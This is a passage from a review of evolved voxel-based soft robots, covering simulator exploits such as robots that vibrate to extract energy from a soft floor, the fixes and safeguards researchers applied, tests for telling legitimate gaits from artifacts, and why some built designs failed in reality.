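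The VoxCAD instructions also suggest setting a "ground damping ratio" to 0.04 "if you feel the robot is too energetic". Despite its name, this is probably a general drag that slows every voxel relative to the ground, even voxels in the air, so it would not target the floor specifically, as the 2013 team's repair did. The user also has to judge by eye how much energy is too much. They might well suspect an error if a small robot skittered across the floor, but a larger robot that covered a tenth of its distance the same way would look normal.

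The team also raised the minimum body size, which excluded the robots with the longest time steps but left the physics unchanged. The smallest body allowed would still get the longest step in the population and could still sink into the floor, though less deeply. A minimum size also rules out legitimate small robots. The 2019 silicone study used an eight-voxel grid, so its minimum could not have been higher than eight.

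The third repair changed how the simulator calculated the time step, so that bodies sank less far into the ground. This repair comes closest to addressing the cause. The collection doesn't describe the new calculation, but if it halved the step for a small body, a voxel would travel half as far before the floor responded, and the largest possible share of free energy would fall to a quarter. Halving the step would also double the number of updates in every trial, which would take more computing time.

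Together, the three changes made the error too small to be worth exploiting, which is enough to redirect an evolutionary search. The floor was still not rigid, and the engine still did not work out the exact moment at which a voxel touches it. The changes also overlap, since the damping and the shorter step would each protect against the other not going far enough.

This is the clearest recorded case of voxel robots exploiting a simulator, because the researchers traced the movement to specific logic in the software and then changed it. The evidence is their own diagnosis, which fits everything else known about how the engine treats the floor. The collection does not report whether the same vibrating bodies still moved in the patched simulator. If they stopped, that would prove the diagnosis directly.

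### Two accounts of the time-step rule

According to the collection, which calls voxels cells, the simulator shortened its time step as the number of voxels increased. But in Hiller and Lipson's published rule, the step depends on the stiffness of the bonds and the masses they join, not on the number of voxels. If the voxels are identical, a pair and a block of a thousand should get the same step, and a robot should gain nothing by shrinking.

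Cheney and colleagues do not settle the matter in their 2013 paper, where they refer readers to Hiller and Lipson for details of the simulator. There are several ways both accounts could be true, or nearly true.

The simplest case involves bone. Because bone is stiff, two touching bone voxels have the highest frequency in the body, and that frequency sets the time step for the whole body. If bone is 100 times stiffer than soft tissue of the same density, a body with two touching bone voxels gets a time step ten times shorter. A robot that lost voxels until no such pair remained would get a time step ten times longer. For a soft foot on the floor, that would raise the largest share of free energy from 0.025% to 2.5%. Small bodies are less likely to contain two touching bone voxels, so smaller robots would tend to get longer time steps.

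A single bone voxel surrounded by soft ones would do even better. Its beams would be only about twice as stiff as those within the soft tissue, so the rule, which checks only the beams, would allow a long step. But if the robot stood on that voxel, the floor would match the bone's stiffness and push back about 50 times more stiffly than any beam in the body. Then ω × dt at the floor would be about 1.1, and the floor's spring could return more energy than the robot landed with. This follows from the published equations, and very small bodies could exploit it most easily. Nobody has shown that the vibrating robots did, and the collection doesn't mention their materials.

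Alternatively, the simulator may have estimated the vibration of the whole body instead of checking each beam. In simulations of sand and other grains, Otsubo, O'Sullivan and Shire determine the longest stable time step from the highest vibration frequency of the entire system. That frequency rises with size. In a row of equal masses joined by equal springs, two masses have a highest frequency of 1.41 × √(k/m), while a very long row approaches 2 × √(k/m). This kind of rule would give the pair a step 1.41 times longer than the long row's and double its largest share of free energy. That fits the direction of the collection's account, but the effect is modest, and Hiller and Lipson describe no such rule.

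Cheney and colleagues' version of the software may also have differed from the published description, or their evolution program may have set the time step before it called the physics engine. This would best fit the collection's wording, since it describes a deliberate link between the number of voxels and the step, and its co-authors include Lipson, who helped write the published rule. Cheney and colleagues archived the source code and parameter settings for their 2013 paper in the Dryad Digital Repository, where a reader could check how that version chose its time step.

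## What do other soft-body platforms record, and how complete is the record?

Outside VoxCad, the best-documented case of suspicious movement comes from 2D-VSR-Sim, a Java simulator for two-dimensional voxel robots, where worms evolved to travel by vibrating. The researchers noticed the vibration but did not trace it to a fault or fix it. Other teams describe safeguards against strange movement but seldom the robots that prompted them, so the published record probably leaves out many cases.

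### Worms that vibrated across rough ground

In *Optimizing the Sensory Apparatus of Voxel-based Soft Robots through Evolution and Babbling*, Ferigo, Medvet and Iacca studied which sensors help a soft robot cross gaps, hills and rough patches. One of their two robot bodies was a worm, a row of seven voxels. They evolved only its controller, a small neural network that reads the sensors 60 times a second and sets how far each voxel swells or shrinks. The score was the worm's average forward speed over 180 simulated seconds.

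Some worms could sense only the area of a few voxels. Others could also sense touch and the velocity of every voxel, and a third group had vision as well. The researchers were surprised that the worms without vision were about as fast as the worms with it, so they watched the robots to find out why. Most of the ten best worms without vision vibrated at high frequency, which made them faster but "less realistic". The few that did not vibrate were much slower, about as fast as the worms with vision. The vibrating worms also coped badly with deep gaps.

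Ferigo and colleagues do not explain the vibration, but they describe a controller network that has no memory and receives a clock signal that repeats every second. The clock alone would make each voxel swell and shrink once a second, so a faster rhythm almost certainly comes from the sensors.

An invented example shows how. Suppose the network multiplies a voxel's touch reading (1 on the ground, 0 off it) by −2 and adds 1. On the ground the sum is −1, and the network's output is tanh(−1) = −0.76, which tells the voxel to swell. In the air the sum is 1, and the output of 0.76 tells it to shrink. The simulator sets the target area to

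resting area × (1 − 0.3 × output)

so the target jumps between 123% and 77% of the resting area whenever the voxel lands or takes off. The voxel pushes itself off the ground, shrinks, lands and pushes off again. Each half of this cycle takes at least one update of 1/60 second, so the voxel could shake up to 30 times a second.

The worms' vibration is probably an exploit, because 2D-VSR-Sim changes the resting length of its muscle springs instantly, while real air-filled voxels would struggle to keep up. However, small machines do cross real tables by vibrating, and nobody has found a false force in this simulator's physics. Running the same worms again with slower muscles would test this explanation, but nobody has done so yet.

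The vibration evolved even though the sensor readings included random noise to imitate real sensors. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, noise of that size would shift the network's sum by about 0.02, while touching the ground shifts it by 2.

They also recorded a flaw that lowered scores. They ran the robots at eight muscle strengths, where the strength is the largest share by which a voxel's area can change. Speed rose with strength up to 0.5 and then fell, because stronger muscles pushed the physics model to its limit and made the robots hard to control. At a strength of 0.8, a free voxel's area can vary ninefold, from 20% to 180% of its resting size. This kind of flaw gives evolved robots no advantage, so in a search that allowed any strength, the affected robots would have died out as bad designs.

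### An unusually fast worm in three dimensions

Something similar may have gone unnoticed in earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Sensing Controllers for Voxel-based Soft Robots* (Talamini, Medvet and colleagues, 2019) compared robots that sense their own movement with robots whose muscles follow a fixed rhythm of 40 cycles per second, using the three-dimensional voxel code of Kriegman and colleagues. A four-voxel worm travelled 146 mm on average without sensing and 3,012 mm with it. The paper reports no exploit and credits the gain to sensing.

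That distance looks suspicious given their published settings. Each trial lasted 10,000 steps of 0.14 milliseconds, or 1.4 seconds, so the sensing worm averaged about 2.15 metres per second. Its voxels appear to be 1 cm wide, because the centre of mass of one of the best worms stayed between about 4 and 5 mm above the floor. At that size, the worm was 4 cm long and covered about 54 body lengths per second.

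The muscles could change each voxel's width by 10% either way, so the worm's length could vary between 36 and 44 mm. If it crawled by stretching and shrinking, it could gain at most 8 mm per cycle and would have needed about 270 cycles a second to reach its speed. The sensing controller could have commanded that, since it set new muscle targets at every step. The worm may instead have moved in long, flat hops, which would need fewer cycles, but the muscles would still have had to get it up to that speed.

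Small bodies gained much more from sensing. The worm travelled about 21 times as far with sensing as without, the six-voxel biped 13 times as far, and the eight-voxel tripod only 16% further. Talamini and colleagues suggest that the tripod's larger network was harder to optimise. This is plausible, but in Cheney and colleagues' simulator, small bodies were also the ones that slid by vibrating.

There is some evidence against an exploit. Talamini and colleagues observed that the sensing worms often looked like real worms. The worms also still covered between 3.1 and 3.5 metres when gravity was tilted in ways they had not encountered during evolution. But the tilted trials used the same floor and muscles, so they could not expose a flaw in either. The paper does not report the frequency of the muscle commands, which would be more informative.

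Testing gaits on other terrains has the same limitation. In *Robustness for Free*, Daly, Casper and colleagues (2023) used 2D-VSR-Sim to optimise gaits for a five-voxel robot on six terrains, including a flat floor, several rows of spikes and a valley. They then ran each gait on the other five. Gaits from a standard optimiser usually slowed down a lot, except those from the valley, the hardest terrain. They report no exploit and attribute the slowdown to specialisation. A gait that depends on one floor's bumps will fail this test, but one that depends on a fault in the contact code can pass, because every terrain uses that code. The robots had no sensors, so they could not have shaken in response to touch, as the worms may have done.

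### Safeguards in fast simulators

In *Evolving soft robotic locomotion in PhysX* (2009), Rieffel, Saunders and colleagues called fast and "suitably realistic" simulation an outstanding challenge. They described two ways of using PhysX, one of which evolved gaits that ran on fixed timing without feedback.

Bhatia and colleagues faced the same challenge in Evolution Gym and describe their safeguards in unusual detail. Their simulator makes 30 updates for every command from the controller, or 1,500 a second, to keep the springs stable. It also uses a version of RK4, the more accurate method that Hiller and Lipson rejected for Voxelyze. But to save time, it calculates the contact forces once before each update and holds them constant until the next, so RK4 improves the simulation of springs much more than that of landings. A voxel that leaves the floor partway through an update still gets the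 full push, as in Voxelyze.

The muscles respond gradually because, at each step, the simulator moves a muscle's resting length only a small part of the way from its current length to the controller's target length. If that part were 10%, and the muscle's actual length kept up with its resting length, the muscle would cover about 65% of the distance in ten steps. Bhatia and colleagues say this favours long, smooth movements over short, abrupt ones, as a real actuator would. A similar change would test Ferigo and colleagues' vibrating worms.

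*Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) further restricts Evolution Gym by letting the controller choose a new action only at every fifth step, to limit fast movements that "might lead to unstable behavior". Evolution Gym accepts 50 commands a second, and this rule reduces that to ten. Swelling and shrinking takes two commands, so deliberate shaking can reach at most five cycles a second, compared with 25 without the rule.

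Evolution Gym also tries to stop bodies from folding into themselves. If a spring stretches or shrinks by more than 25% (3% in rigid voxels), the simulator moves its ends to reduce the strain. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that very strong muscles can overcome this, so they count the colliding pairs of surface voxels that are not neighbours. If these pairs outnumber the surface voxels, they deduct 3 points from the robot's reward and restart the trial. By comparison, reaching the end of the walking course earns a 1-point bonus.

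This check prevents a serious error. The simulator pushes overlapping voxels apart with a force proportional to the depth of the overlap, which can make a tightly folded body spring open with energy that its muscles never supplied. But the threshold is high. A solid 5 × 5 robot has 16 surface voxels, so it can have 16 colliding pairs without a penalty, and a leg that sinks slightly into the body would not trigger the check.

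The reward formulas include safeguards of a different kind. In the throwing task, the robot earns a point for each unit it moves the box forward and loses a point for each unit it moves its own body away from the start. Carrying the box five units forward therefore scores 0, while staying put and throwing it five units scores 5. In the lifting task, the robot loses points for moving the box sideways, so it cannot do well by dragging the box out of the hole at an angle.

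Recent work still relies on this physics. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) describes the same springs and contact forces that grow with penetration. According to the paper, better manufacturing of soft robots should narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Better manufacturing can make a physical voxel behave more like a simulated one, but it cannot correct errors in how the simulator models the floor.

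### What precautions can and cannot prove

A precaution shows that someone thought a problem was possible, but not that it occurred, because careful engineers also add safeguards in advance. Researchers' stated reasons for a precaution therefore deserve as much attention as the precaution itself.

| Precaution | Used by | Strategy it blocks | Reason the researchers give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger minimum body size | Cheney and colleagues | Tiny bodies sliding by vibration | They had seen it happen |
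| Quarter-second settling period before scoring | Kriegman and colleagues | Gaining distance by falling over | Bodies fall under gravity before they walk |
| Smaller muscle swing in shrunken voxels | Kriegman and colleagues | Neighbouring voxels shrinking into each other | To prevent overlap |
| New action only at every fifth step | *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* | Rapid shaking | Fast movements might become unstable |
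| Gradual muscle response | Bhatia and colleagues | Short, abrupt jerks | Real actuators move smoothly |
| Penalty and restart for self-folding | Bhatia and colleagues | Gaining energy from overlapping voxels | Bodies can still fold despite the other limits |
| Sensor noise | Ferigo and colleagues | Relying on unrealistically exact readings | Real sensors are noisy |
| Penalty for moving while throwing | Bhatia and colleagues | Carrying the box instead of throwing it | The robot should not move far from its start |

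Only the first row is based on a documented exploit. Some of the other precautions may also respond to something the researchers saw. The self-folding check in particular looks like a second safeguard, added after the strain limits proved too weak. But the researchers don't describe a robot that benefited from folding, and a programmer who understood the contact code could have predicted the problem.

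The table also leaves out problems that researchers solved by changing a setting until the simulation looked right. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) used Voxelyze to simulate robots with inflatable outer bladders. The researchers started with a stiffness of 100 kilopascals and a density of 1,000 kg/m³, then repeatedly changed these values to make the simulation faster and more stable while keeping its behaviour realistic. They adjusted other settings until simulated and physical robots with the same controllers behaved alike on flat and sloping surfaces.

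Comparing a simulation with a physical robot is good practice, and few studies do it. But readers can't tell from the final settings what went wrong at the earlier ones. The early robots may have exploded, slid without effort or merely run slowly.

### How surprises drop out of papers

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, who led the work on *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tried to recover some of these lost stories by sending a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a selected submission became a co-author of the collection, which gave people a reason to contribute.

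The collection also explains why so few of the stories had been published. Researchers tend to see an exploit as a distraction from their research question, so they fix the bug and start again. Surprise is also subjective and doesn't suit the impersonal style of scientific papers. Most of the stories had spread only by word of mouth, in labs and at conferences.

The public hears of an exploit only if someone looks at the winning robot, realises that its movement is wrong, finds the cause, remembers the story and thinks it worth telling. For the 2018 collection, the organisers also had to choose it. Cheney and colleagues' vibrating robots met all these conditions. Nobody found the cause of the vibration in Ferigo and colleagues' worms, and it would probably have gone unreported if it hadn't explained a puzzling result in a paper about sensors.

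Papers and anecdote collections are biased in opposite directions. Papers usually leave out exploits that the researchers fixed, which makes simulators look more reliable than they are. The collection of 32 published anecdotes, which its organisers call "greatest hits", leaves out thousands of uneventful runs, which makes exploits look more common than they are. It is also a poor guide to soft robots in particular, because its anecdotes come from all of digital evolution.

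### Why nobody can state a rate

Researchers have published neither a count of exploits in soft robots nor a count of the runs in which one could have occurred, so the exploit rate is unknown. A lab that reports one exploit may have run ten evolutionary experiments or ten thousand.

Ferigo and colleagues' study comes closest to providing both numbers. Their main comparison covered 100 evolutionary runs, ten for each of ten combinations of body and sensors. They report that a majority of the ten worms without vision vibrated, so at least six of the 100 runs (6%) produced a vibrating winner. The true share may be higher, because they report this sorting by eye for only one of the ten combinations. If some worms with vision also vibrated, that would help explain why the two groups were about equally fast overall.

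Even a full count for that study would be weak evidence about other simulators, because Sodarace's two-dimensional racers, Evolution Gym's flat voxels and VoxCad's cubes use different contact rules. Researchers also change the time step and damping between projects.

The length of the search matters too. If one design in 100,000 can exploit a certain flaw, and a search tests designs independently, a run of 30,000 trials, like those of Cheney and colleagues, would have a 26% chance of finding at least one such design. Kriegman and colleagues' 6,561 designs would have a 6% chance. The chance could be much higher in real searches, because they breed from their best designs, so a weak version of an exploit can lead to a strong one.

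A study that could measure a rate would need to log the following for every run, including those that the researchers abandoned:

- **Version and settings.** These include the engine version, time step, damping, friction, minimum body size and muscle limits, with the date of every change and the reason for it. A bug fix made halfway through a project would then count as evidence.
- **Energy.** The simulator would record the work done by the muscles, the change in the body's energy, and the losses to friction and damping. If a body gains more energy than its muscles supplied, the excess must come from an error.
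- **Warning signs.** Useful ones are the deepest floor penetration, the largest strain, the number of overlapping voxels, the top speed in body lengths per second, and the main frequency of the muscle commands. The last two would settle most of the doubts about the fast worm.
- **Reruns of the winner.** The researchers would run each winning robot again with half the time step, with slower muscles and, if possible, in a different simulator. They would report how much of its distance it kept.
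- **Verdicts.** Two people would watch each winner without seeing its score and label its movement as normal, surprising or suspicious. They would write their criteria before the first run. A suspicious robot would count as an exploit only if correcting a specific flaw made its score collapse.

The number of runs would also have to be large. If 100 runs produced no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 runs with no exploit.

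Most of this would take little extra computing. The log of warning signs uses only numbers that the simulator already calculates, and only the winner needs rerunning. Halving the time step doubles the computing time of a trial, but a handful of such reruns would add well under 0.1% to the total for a run of 30,000 trials.

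## Which odd gaits were legitimate solutions?

Most of the strange gaits reported in voxel robots look legitimate. A viewer can see which parts of the body push and which grip, and the robots do not travel implausibly far for the muscles they have. But researchers have judged nearly all of these gaits by eye. Published accounts seldom include a rerun under changed physics or a check of the energy source, so some verdicts are firmer than others and a few gaits remain doubtful.

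The richest collection of legitimate odd gaits comes from the 2013 experiment by Cheney and colleagues, whose software also produced the vibrating robots. They ran each version of the experiment 35 times, with 30 designs per generation for 1,000 generations, or about a million trials per version. Each robot had ten muscle cycles to travel as far as it could.

The median winner covered less than four body lengths in that time. For a body that spans the ten-voxel grid, this means at most four voxels per cycle. A ten-voxel leg moves a body that far by swinging through about 23°, so distances like these don't require a hidden source of energy.

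### Six ways to cross a floor

Cheney and colleagues sorted the winners into six named gaits and a group for the rest. They defined the categories to limit subjectivity and archived every evolved robot so that others could check the labels.

The L-Walker has a blocky, L-shaped body and moves by opening and closing at the bend as if hinged. The Incher has a sharp spine and moves like an inchworm, arching its back to draw its hind leg up to its front legs, then flattening out and reaching forward. Push-Pull is a looser category of robots that push themselves along with a hind leg, often a large one, and usually twist or tip a front limb or head to pull themselves forward between pushes. Many of them have a recognisable head on a thinner neck, which surprised the researchers.

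The Jitter, also called the Bouncer, is a long body that moves forward by bouncing its back end up and down. The Jumper stands upright, springs into the air and uses its weight to angle the jump and the fall. Both are often made mainly of one muscle material. The Wings robot turns about a vertical axis. It brings two arms round in front, then pushes them down and out to the sides, moving forward with each flap.

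Less common winners included a four-legged robot that trotted, moving opposite legs together, and a robot that pulled itself along with a trunk-like front limb.

All of these gaits meet the experimenters' goal of getting far from the start, though nobody specified them. The Incher, the L-Walker and the trot are the easiest to accept as legitimate, because some part of the body always grips the floor while another part moves. A bouncing robot is harder to judge, because the soft simulated floor may supply part of the bounce.

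### What a cost on voxels changed

Cheney and colleagues ran the experiment in four versions. One scored robots on distance alone, and the others reduced the score according to the number of voxels, the number of muscle voxels, or the number of connections between neighbouring voxels. They likened these penalties, respectively, to the effort of carrying weight, the energy that muscles use, and the overheating of a compact animal in a warm place.

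The penalties had little effect on how far the robots travelled. Only the penalty on muscle voxels made them significantly slower than robots evolved without penalties. The penalties changed the robots' bodies much more: robots evolved without them had more voxels, and robots penalized for muscle contained more passive tissue.

L-Walkers were also more common without a cost on voxels, while Jitters, Jumpers and Wings did not evolve in any of the 35 runs without that cost. A gait with a true frequency of up to about 8% could fail to appear in 35 runs, so these three may only be rare without the cost. The absence of all three is still a clear pattern.

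Cheney and colleagues interpret it as adaptation to different selection pressures. A light body is easier to throw into the air, which plausibly explains why a penalty that reduces bulk favours hopping. This fits a second part of the experiment, in which robots made from a single muscle material could do little except jump or bounce, and stopped improving early. Adding soft passive tissue allowed L-Walkers and more complex jumps, and adding the opposing muscle allowed most of the other gaits.

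The same pattern may instead come from simulation error. The team's repairs reduced the error behind the vibrating robots but did not remove it, and small bodies had benefited from it most. A penalty that favours small bodies could therefore produce bouncing gaits because those bodies benefit from the error. The 2013 paper reports no rerun with a smaller time step, so both explanations remain open. The Jitter is the most doubtful of the six gaits because, like the vibrating robots, it moves by shaking against the floor. Rerunning the Jitters from the public archive with smaller time steps could settle the question.

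### Muscles and bones that nobody placed

The Incher's body has large patches of green muscle and opposing red muscle, divided along a diagonal, so one side lengthens as the other shortens and the body bends. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* compares this to the biceps and triceps in a human arm and classifies it as convergence with biology, separately from the exploits it describes.

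A rough calculation shows why the arrangement helps. If the muscles' volume changes by 20% in either direction, a muscle voxel's width varies between about 93% and 106% of its resting value. A strip ten voxels long and two thick, with green above and red below, would then bend by at most about 58°, according to the standard formula for two-layer strips. It would bend only about half as far if the red layer were passive tissue of the same stiffness. A green-and-red strip four voxels thick would bend 29°, still enough for the stride calculated earlier.

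The collection's other example is a robot that gallops somewhat like a horse. Stiff dark blue voxels inside its legs let them be longer and thinner without buckling under the body. However, Cheney and colleagues found that evolution rarely used the stiff material, and that adding it to the other three materials did not significantly change how far the robots went.

The experimenters supplied two muscles that work in opposition and a material as stiff as bone, and evolution found where to put them. The CPPN encoding also favours large patches of one material, so muscle-like regions were likely from the start. The arrangement is still fairly surprising, because no rule specified that opposing patches should sit on either side of a bend or that stiff voxels belong in the legs.

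In a preliminary test by Cheney and colleagues, another robot evolved "teeth," projections that hooked onto raised rings in its path and pulled it across them. This is a sensible way to use an obstacle, and climbing animals do the same. But the contact between the teeth and the rings matters more than contact does in any walking gait, and the engine simulates such collisions only roughly.

### The contest with human designers

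Cheney and colleagues also asked several scientists, with and without engineering backgrounds, to design fast robots by hand using the same grid and materials. None of their designs beat the evolved robots, and the scientists remarked on how hard it was to make an efficient walker.

This is weak evidence, and the researchers say the sample was too small for hard data. They don't report how many people took part, how long each spent, or how many designs each could test. A person trying one design every five minutes would need more than 100 days nonstop to match the 30,000 trials of a single evolutionary run, so the contest compares a very long search with a short one. The score also came from the simulator. Human designers rely on intuitions about real matter, while evolution can also exploit the simulator's errors, so a higher score does not show that the evolved body is the better robot.

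The contest suggests that, with four materials and a thousand positions, a good walker is not obvious even to an intelligent person, so the winners are likely to surprise people even when nothing is wrong with them.

### Squeezing out of a cage

Rigid robots walk well on flat floors, so Cheney, Bongard and Lipson (2015), in *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces*, chose a task that needs a soft body. They put each robot, up to 11 voxels on a side, into a rigid cage with a round hole in each wall. Each hole was 10 voxels across and had about 65% of the area of the robot's largest possible face.

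In one set of runs, the researchers scored robots by how far their most distant voxel got from the centre of the cage, and in another by how many voxels were outside the cage after 20 muscle cycles. Size was a second objective, because a tiny robot could walk out. For the final comparison, the researchers kept only robots with at least one cross-section that spanned the full 11 voxels in both directions.

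The best reaching robots stretched an average of 15.7 voxels beyond the cage, or 1.43 times their original length. Many unrolled or pushed out one long arm while the rest of the body stayed inside. In runs scored by the number of voxels outside the cage, the winners got an average of 140 out, and the best got out 611 of its 1,130. One robot folded its sides in and escaped completely, but only when the researchers gave it more than the original 20 cycles. Softer material helped, as winners with a tenth of the stiffness were larger and got an average of 174 voxels out.

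Unlike the 2013 walkers, most winners used a single muscle material, so their whole bodies shrank at once. The muscles changed length by 14%, which narrows a face 11 voxels wide to about 9.5 at full contraction. That is less than the width of the hole, although the corners still have to fold.

The researchers made VoxCad check every voxel for collisions at every step, not only those on the surface, so that no robot could pass through the bars themselves. This took up to six times the computing time. They also found a small flaw in their scoring. They had planned to measure each robot at the end of a muscle cycle, when every voxel should be at its resting size, but the time steps probably did not land exactly on that moment. A single-muscle robot measured while slightly swollen would reach slightly further.

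A larger doubt is that a squeezed block in Voxelyze does not bulge as rubber does. A solid rubber block pressed from a full 11 × 11 face into the hole's area would have to grow about 54% longer, whereas the simulated block can lose a third of its volume as it passes through. Robots with thin, folded bodies depend much less on this loss of volume than solid ones do. Squeezing through the hole is a legitimate strategy, as octopuses show, but the simulator probably makes it too easy for the bulkiest robots.

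### Swimming, walking and moving between them

Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, evolved robots on land and in simulated water, using five material stiffnesses from 0.001 to 10 megapascals. They ran evolution 15 times, for 5,000 generations each, for every combination of environment and stiffness. The algorithm rewarded distance traveled, a low share of muscle voxels and a small body. Each trial lasted a fixed number of muscle cycles, so a robot could not fit in more strokes by shaking faster.

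On land, stiffer robots went further, though the gain levelled off at 1 megapascal. At 0.01 megapascals they crawled and inched, at 0.1 they bounced and ran, and at the two highest values they walked upright, some of them switching between two legs and four mid-run. The softest robots could not propel themselves, but they exploited the fitness measure slightly by gaining a little distance as gravity flattened them and they sprawled. The researchers noticed this and reported it as a failure to walk.

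The simulator may overstate how badly soft bodies walk on land. Voxelyze's floor is usually as soft as the foot on it. If Corucci and colleagues kept that floor, the softest robots stood on one 10,000 times softer than the stiffest robots did, so the experiment changed the stiffness of both the body and the floor. The paper does not discuss this. The direction of the result is still believable, because real soft animals do collapse out of water.

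For water, they turned gravity off and added a drag force to every small facet of the body's surface:

F = −½ρC_dAv²

ρ is the density of the fluid, C_d is a drag coefficient set to 1.5, A is the facet's area and v is its speed at right angles to its own surface. A flexible flap can swim under this rule. If it spreads wide as it pushes back and folds to half its area as it returns at the same speed, the return stroke meets half the resistance, and the difference drives the body forward.

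In simulated water, softer robots went further, and a middle stiffness of 0.1 megapascals gave the best distance for the amount of muscle used. Most of the swimmers had tentacles or flapping wings, many of them passive. Some of the fastest were tubes open at both ends. A squid closes one end and squirts water out of the other, but the simulated water gives no thrust for a jet, so evolution opened the front to reduce drag. The open tube is a legitimate solution for this simplified fluid, and Corucci and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to the simulation.

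Some of the best swimmers made of the stiffest material are more suspicious. Parts of their bodies collided, setting off fast vibrations that produced thrust. The collisions may have added energy, as the floor did for the vibrating robots, and the paper does not report whether the energy balanced.

The researchers also moved whole populations between land and water halfway through 9,000 generations. Populations that started on land produced worse swimmers than populations that evolved only in water. Starting in water seemed to help walking, but the difference was not statistically significant. In several family lines, tentacles that had propelled a swimmer became shorter after the move to land and served as legs.

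### Rolling, and bodies for other gravities

*How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) reports rolling among the gaits of virtual robots that change shape during their lifetimes. Rolling is a legitimate solution when robots are scored on distance, because covering distance doesn't require legs. To roll over one edge, a cube has to lift its centre of mass by about 21% of its width, while an eight-sided body of the same width needs only about 4%. A change in shape can therefore make a large difference to how easily a robot rolls.

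A body that rolls under its own power gains distance in every cycle, while a tall body that topples gains it only once. Doubling the length of the trial should therefore roughly double a rolling robot's distance but barely change a toppling robot's.

Researchers evolved small Voxelyze robots, at most 4 × 4 × 4 voxels, under Earth's gravity, Martian gravity and gravity of 0.1 m/s², which imitated buoyancy in water without its drag. In all three, the fastest robots had between about three and 17 separately moving parts, and most were symmetrical from left to right. One successful layout had four legs in a diamond, with one at the front, one at the back and one on each side, and it walked as well as the familiar layout with a leg at each corner.

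The bodies were also specialised for their own worlds. The researchers took the 50 best bodies from each world and evolved new muscle timing for them in the other two. Bodies from the near-weightless world could not match the native bodies on Mars or Earth, and bodies from Mars and Earth did poorly when nearly weightless. The researchers also found that short trials favoured robots that launched themselves quickly and then fell over or curved away, so they let each trial run for 30 seconds.

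### How to tell a gait from an artifact

The usual way to check a gait is to watch the winning robot, which the 2018 collection recommends doing routinely. This catches a robot that drifts without visibly pushing, but not a plausible-looking walk that gets a third of its distance from an error. Four kinds of rerun can do better, and each exposes different faults.

Rerunning the same robot with the time step halved, then halved again, shows whether its gait depends on the step. If the robot travels 3.0 body lengths, then 2.9, then 2.88, the results are settling on a value, so the gait doesn't depend on the step. If it travels 3.0, then 1.4, then 0.5, much of the original distance came from the large step. This is the right test for robots that bounce, because the energy that a landing can gain from floor penetration falls with the square of the step. It doesn't help with faults unrelated to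 the step, such as a floor that is too soft.

One way to test a gait is to replace each voxel with eight of half the width, keeping the robot's shape and muscle pattern, and run the simulation again. If the gait is legitimate, the robot should still travel most of its original distance. In Voxelyze, this change also makes the floor stiffer, because each contact becomes four with half the stiffness each, so the total stiffness doubles and a resting body sinks half as far. The rerun needs about 16 times as much computation.

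A gait that works at only one exact value of friction is fragile, but so is ice skating, so failing when friction changes doesn't prove that a gait is an exploit. Turning friction off completely is a clearer test. On a flat floor without friction, nothing can push a robot sideways, so its centre of mass has to stay where it was. If the robot still travels, the code is adding a false force somewhere. The vibrating robots might well have passed this test, though, because they seem to have used ordinary friction to turn false energy into movement.

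Over a full cycle of a steady gait, the work done by the muscles must equal the energy lost to friction and damping. If the muscles supply 2 joules per cycle and the losses total 5 joules, the simulator has added 3 joules. Counting energy this way would be the most direct check on the Jitters and the stiff swimmers.

The published accounts of the three best-documented studies report almost none of this.

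| Study | Smaller time step | Finer voxels | Changed friction | Energy count | Nearest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheney and colleagues, 2013 | No | In part | No | No | Written gait definitions and a public archive |
| Cheney and colleagues, 2015 | No | No | No | No | Collisions checked for every voxel at every step; some winners rerun for 100 cycles |
| Corucci and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Five stiffnesses, on land and in water |

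The partial entry refers to new evolutionary runs at 5, 10 and 20 voxels per side. Robots did about equally well at each size, but the researchers lacked the resources for a rigorous comparison. They also evolved new robots at each size instead of rerunning old ones, so the result shows that the method works at several resolutions but provides little evidence about any single gait. The longer trials in the cage study brought no significant improvement, which the researchers thought was because the robots had not been rewarded for moving well after their 20 cycles ended.

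Two of the studies also use a penalty or an objective to represent energy, but it measures the amount of muscle in the body, not the energy used. A robot with very little muscle could still be taking most of its energy from the floor.

Even a robot that passed all four tests might not work outside the computer. Voxelyze's simulated muscles have almost unlimited strength, and all their work would count as properly supplied energy, but a physical robot would need real muscles that strong.

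## Why did some designs fail once they were built?

Three attempts to build voxel robots from simulated designs fell short. A foam robot crawled correctly, but only inside a pressure chamber, because its muscles could not work anywhere else. A large silicone robot took on roughly the evolved shape but could not walk, because it had one air line where the simulated robot had 140 separately timed muscles. Some much smaller silicone robots moved, but the two best travelled in the opposite direction from their simulated versions.

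The 2025 survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* divides the gap between simulation and reality into differences in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. The foam robot and the large silicone robot fell short mainly on actuation. Only the small robots give good reason to suspect an error in the simulated physics.

### A foam robot that crawled in a pressure chamber

Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Soft Robots*, evolved soft bodies that crawled by swelling, and built one of them from two foams. Closed-cell foam served as the muscle because it traps gas in tiny bubbles, which swell when the surrounding pressure falls and shrink when it rises. Open-cell foam served as the passive tissue because air can flow in and out without changing its size.

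*Challenges and Opportunities for Design, Simulation, and Fabrication of Soft Robots* (Lipson, 2014) reports that the team cut the foam with a laser, stacked the sticky-backed layers, placed the robot in a pressure chamber and cycled the pressure. The robot crawled across the chamber floor with "the correct kinematics". A modest change in pressure can be enough for this. If the bubble walls offered no resistance, lowering the pressure from 101 to 84 kilopascals would make the trapped gas swell by 20%.

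Hiller and Lipson reported a 15% difference between the robot's simulated and physical performance. They also evolved beams that bent into chosen shapes, and the physical beams matched the simulation to within 0.5 to 7.6%. Friction with the floor may explain some of the robot's error, but it could not affect the beams, which were held at one end and did not touch the floor.

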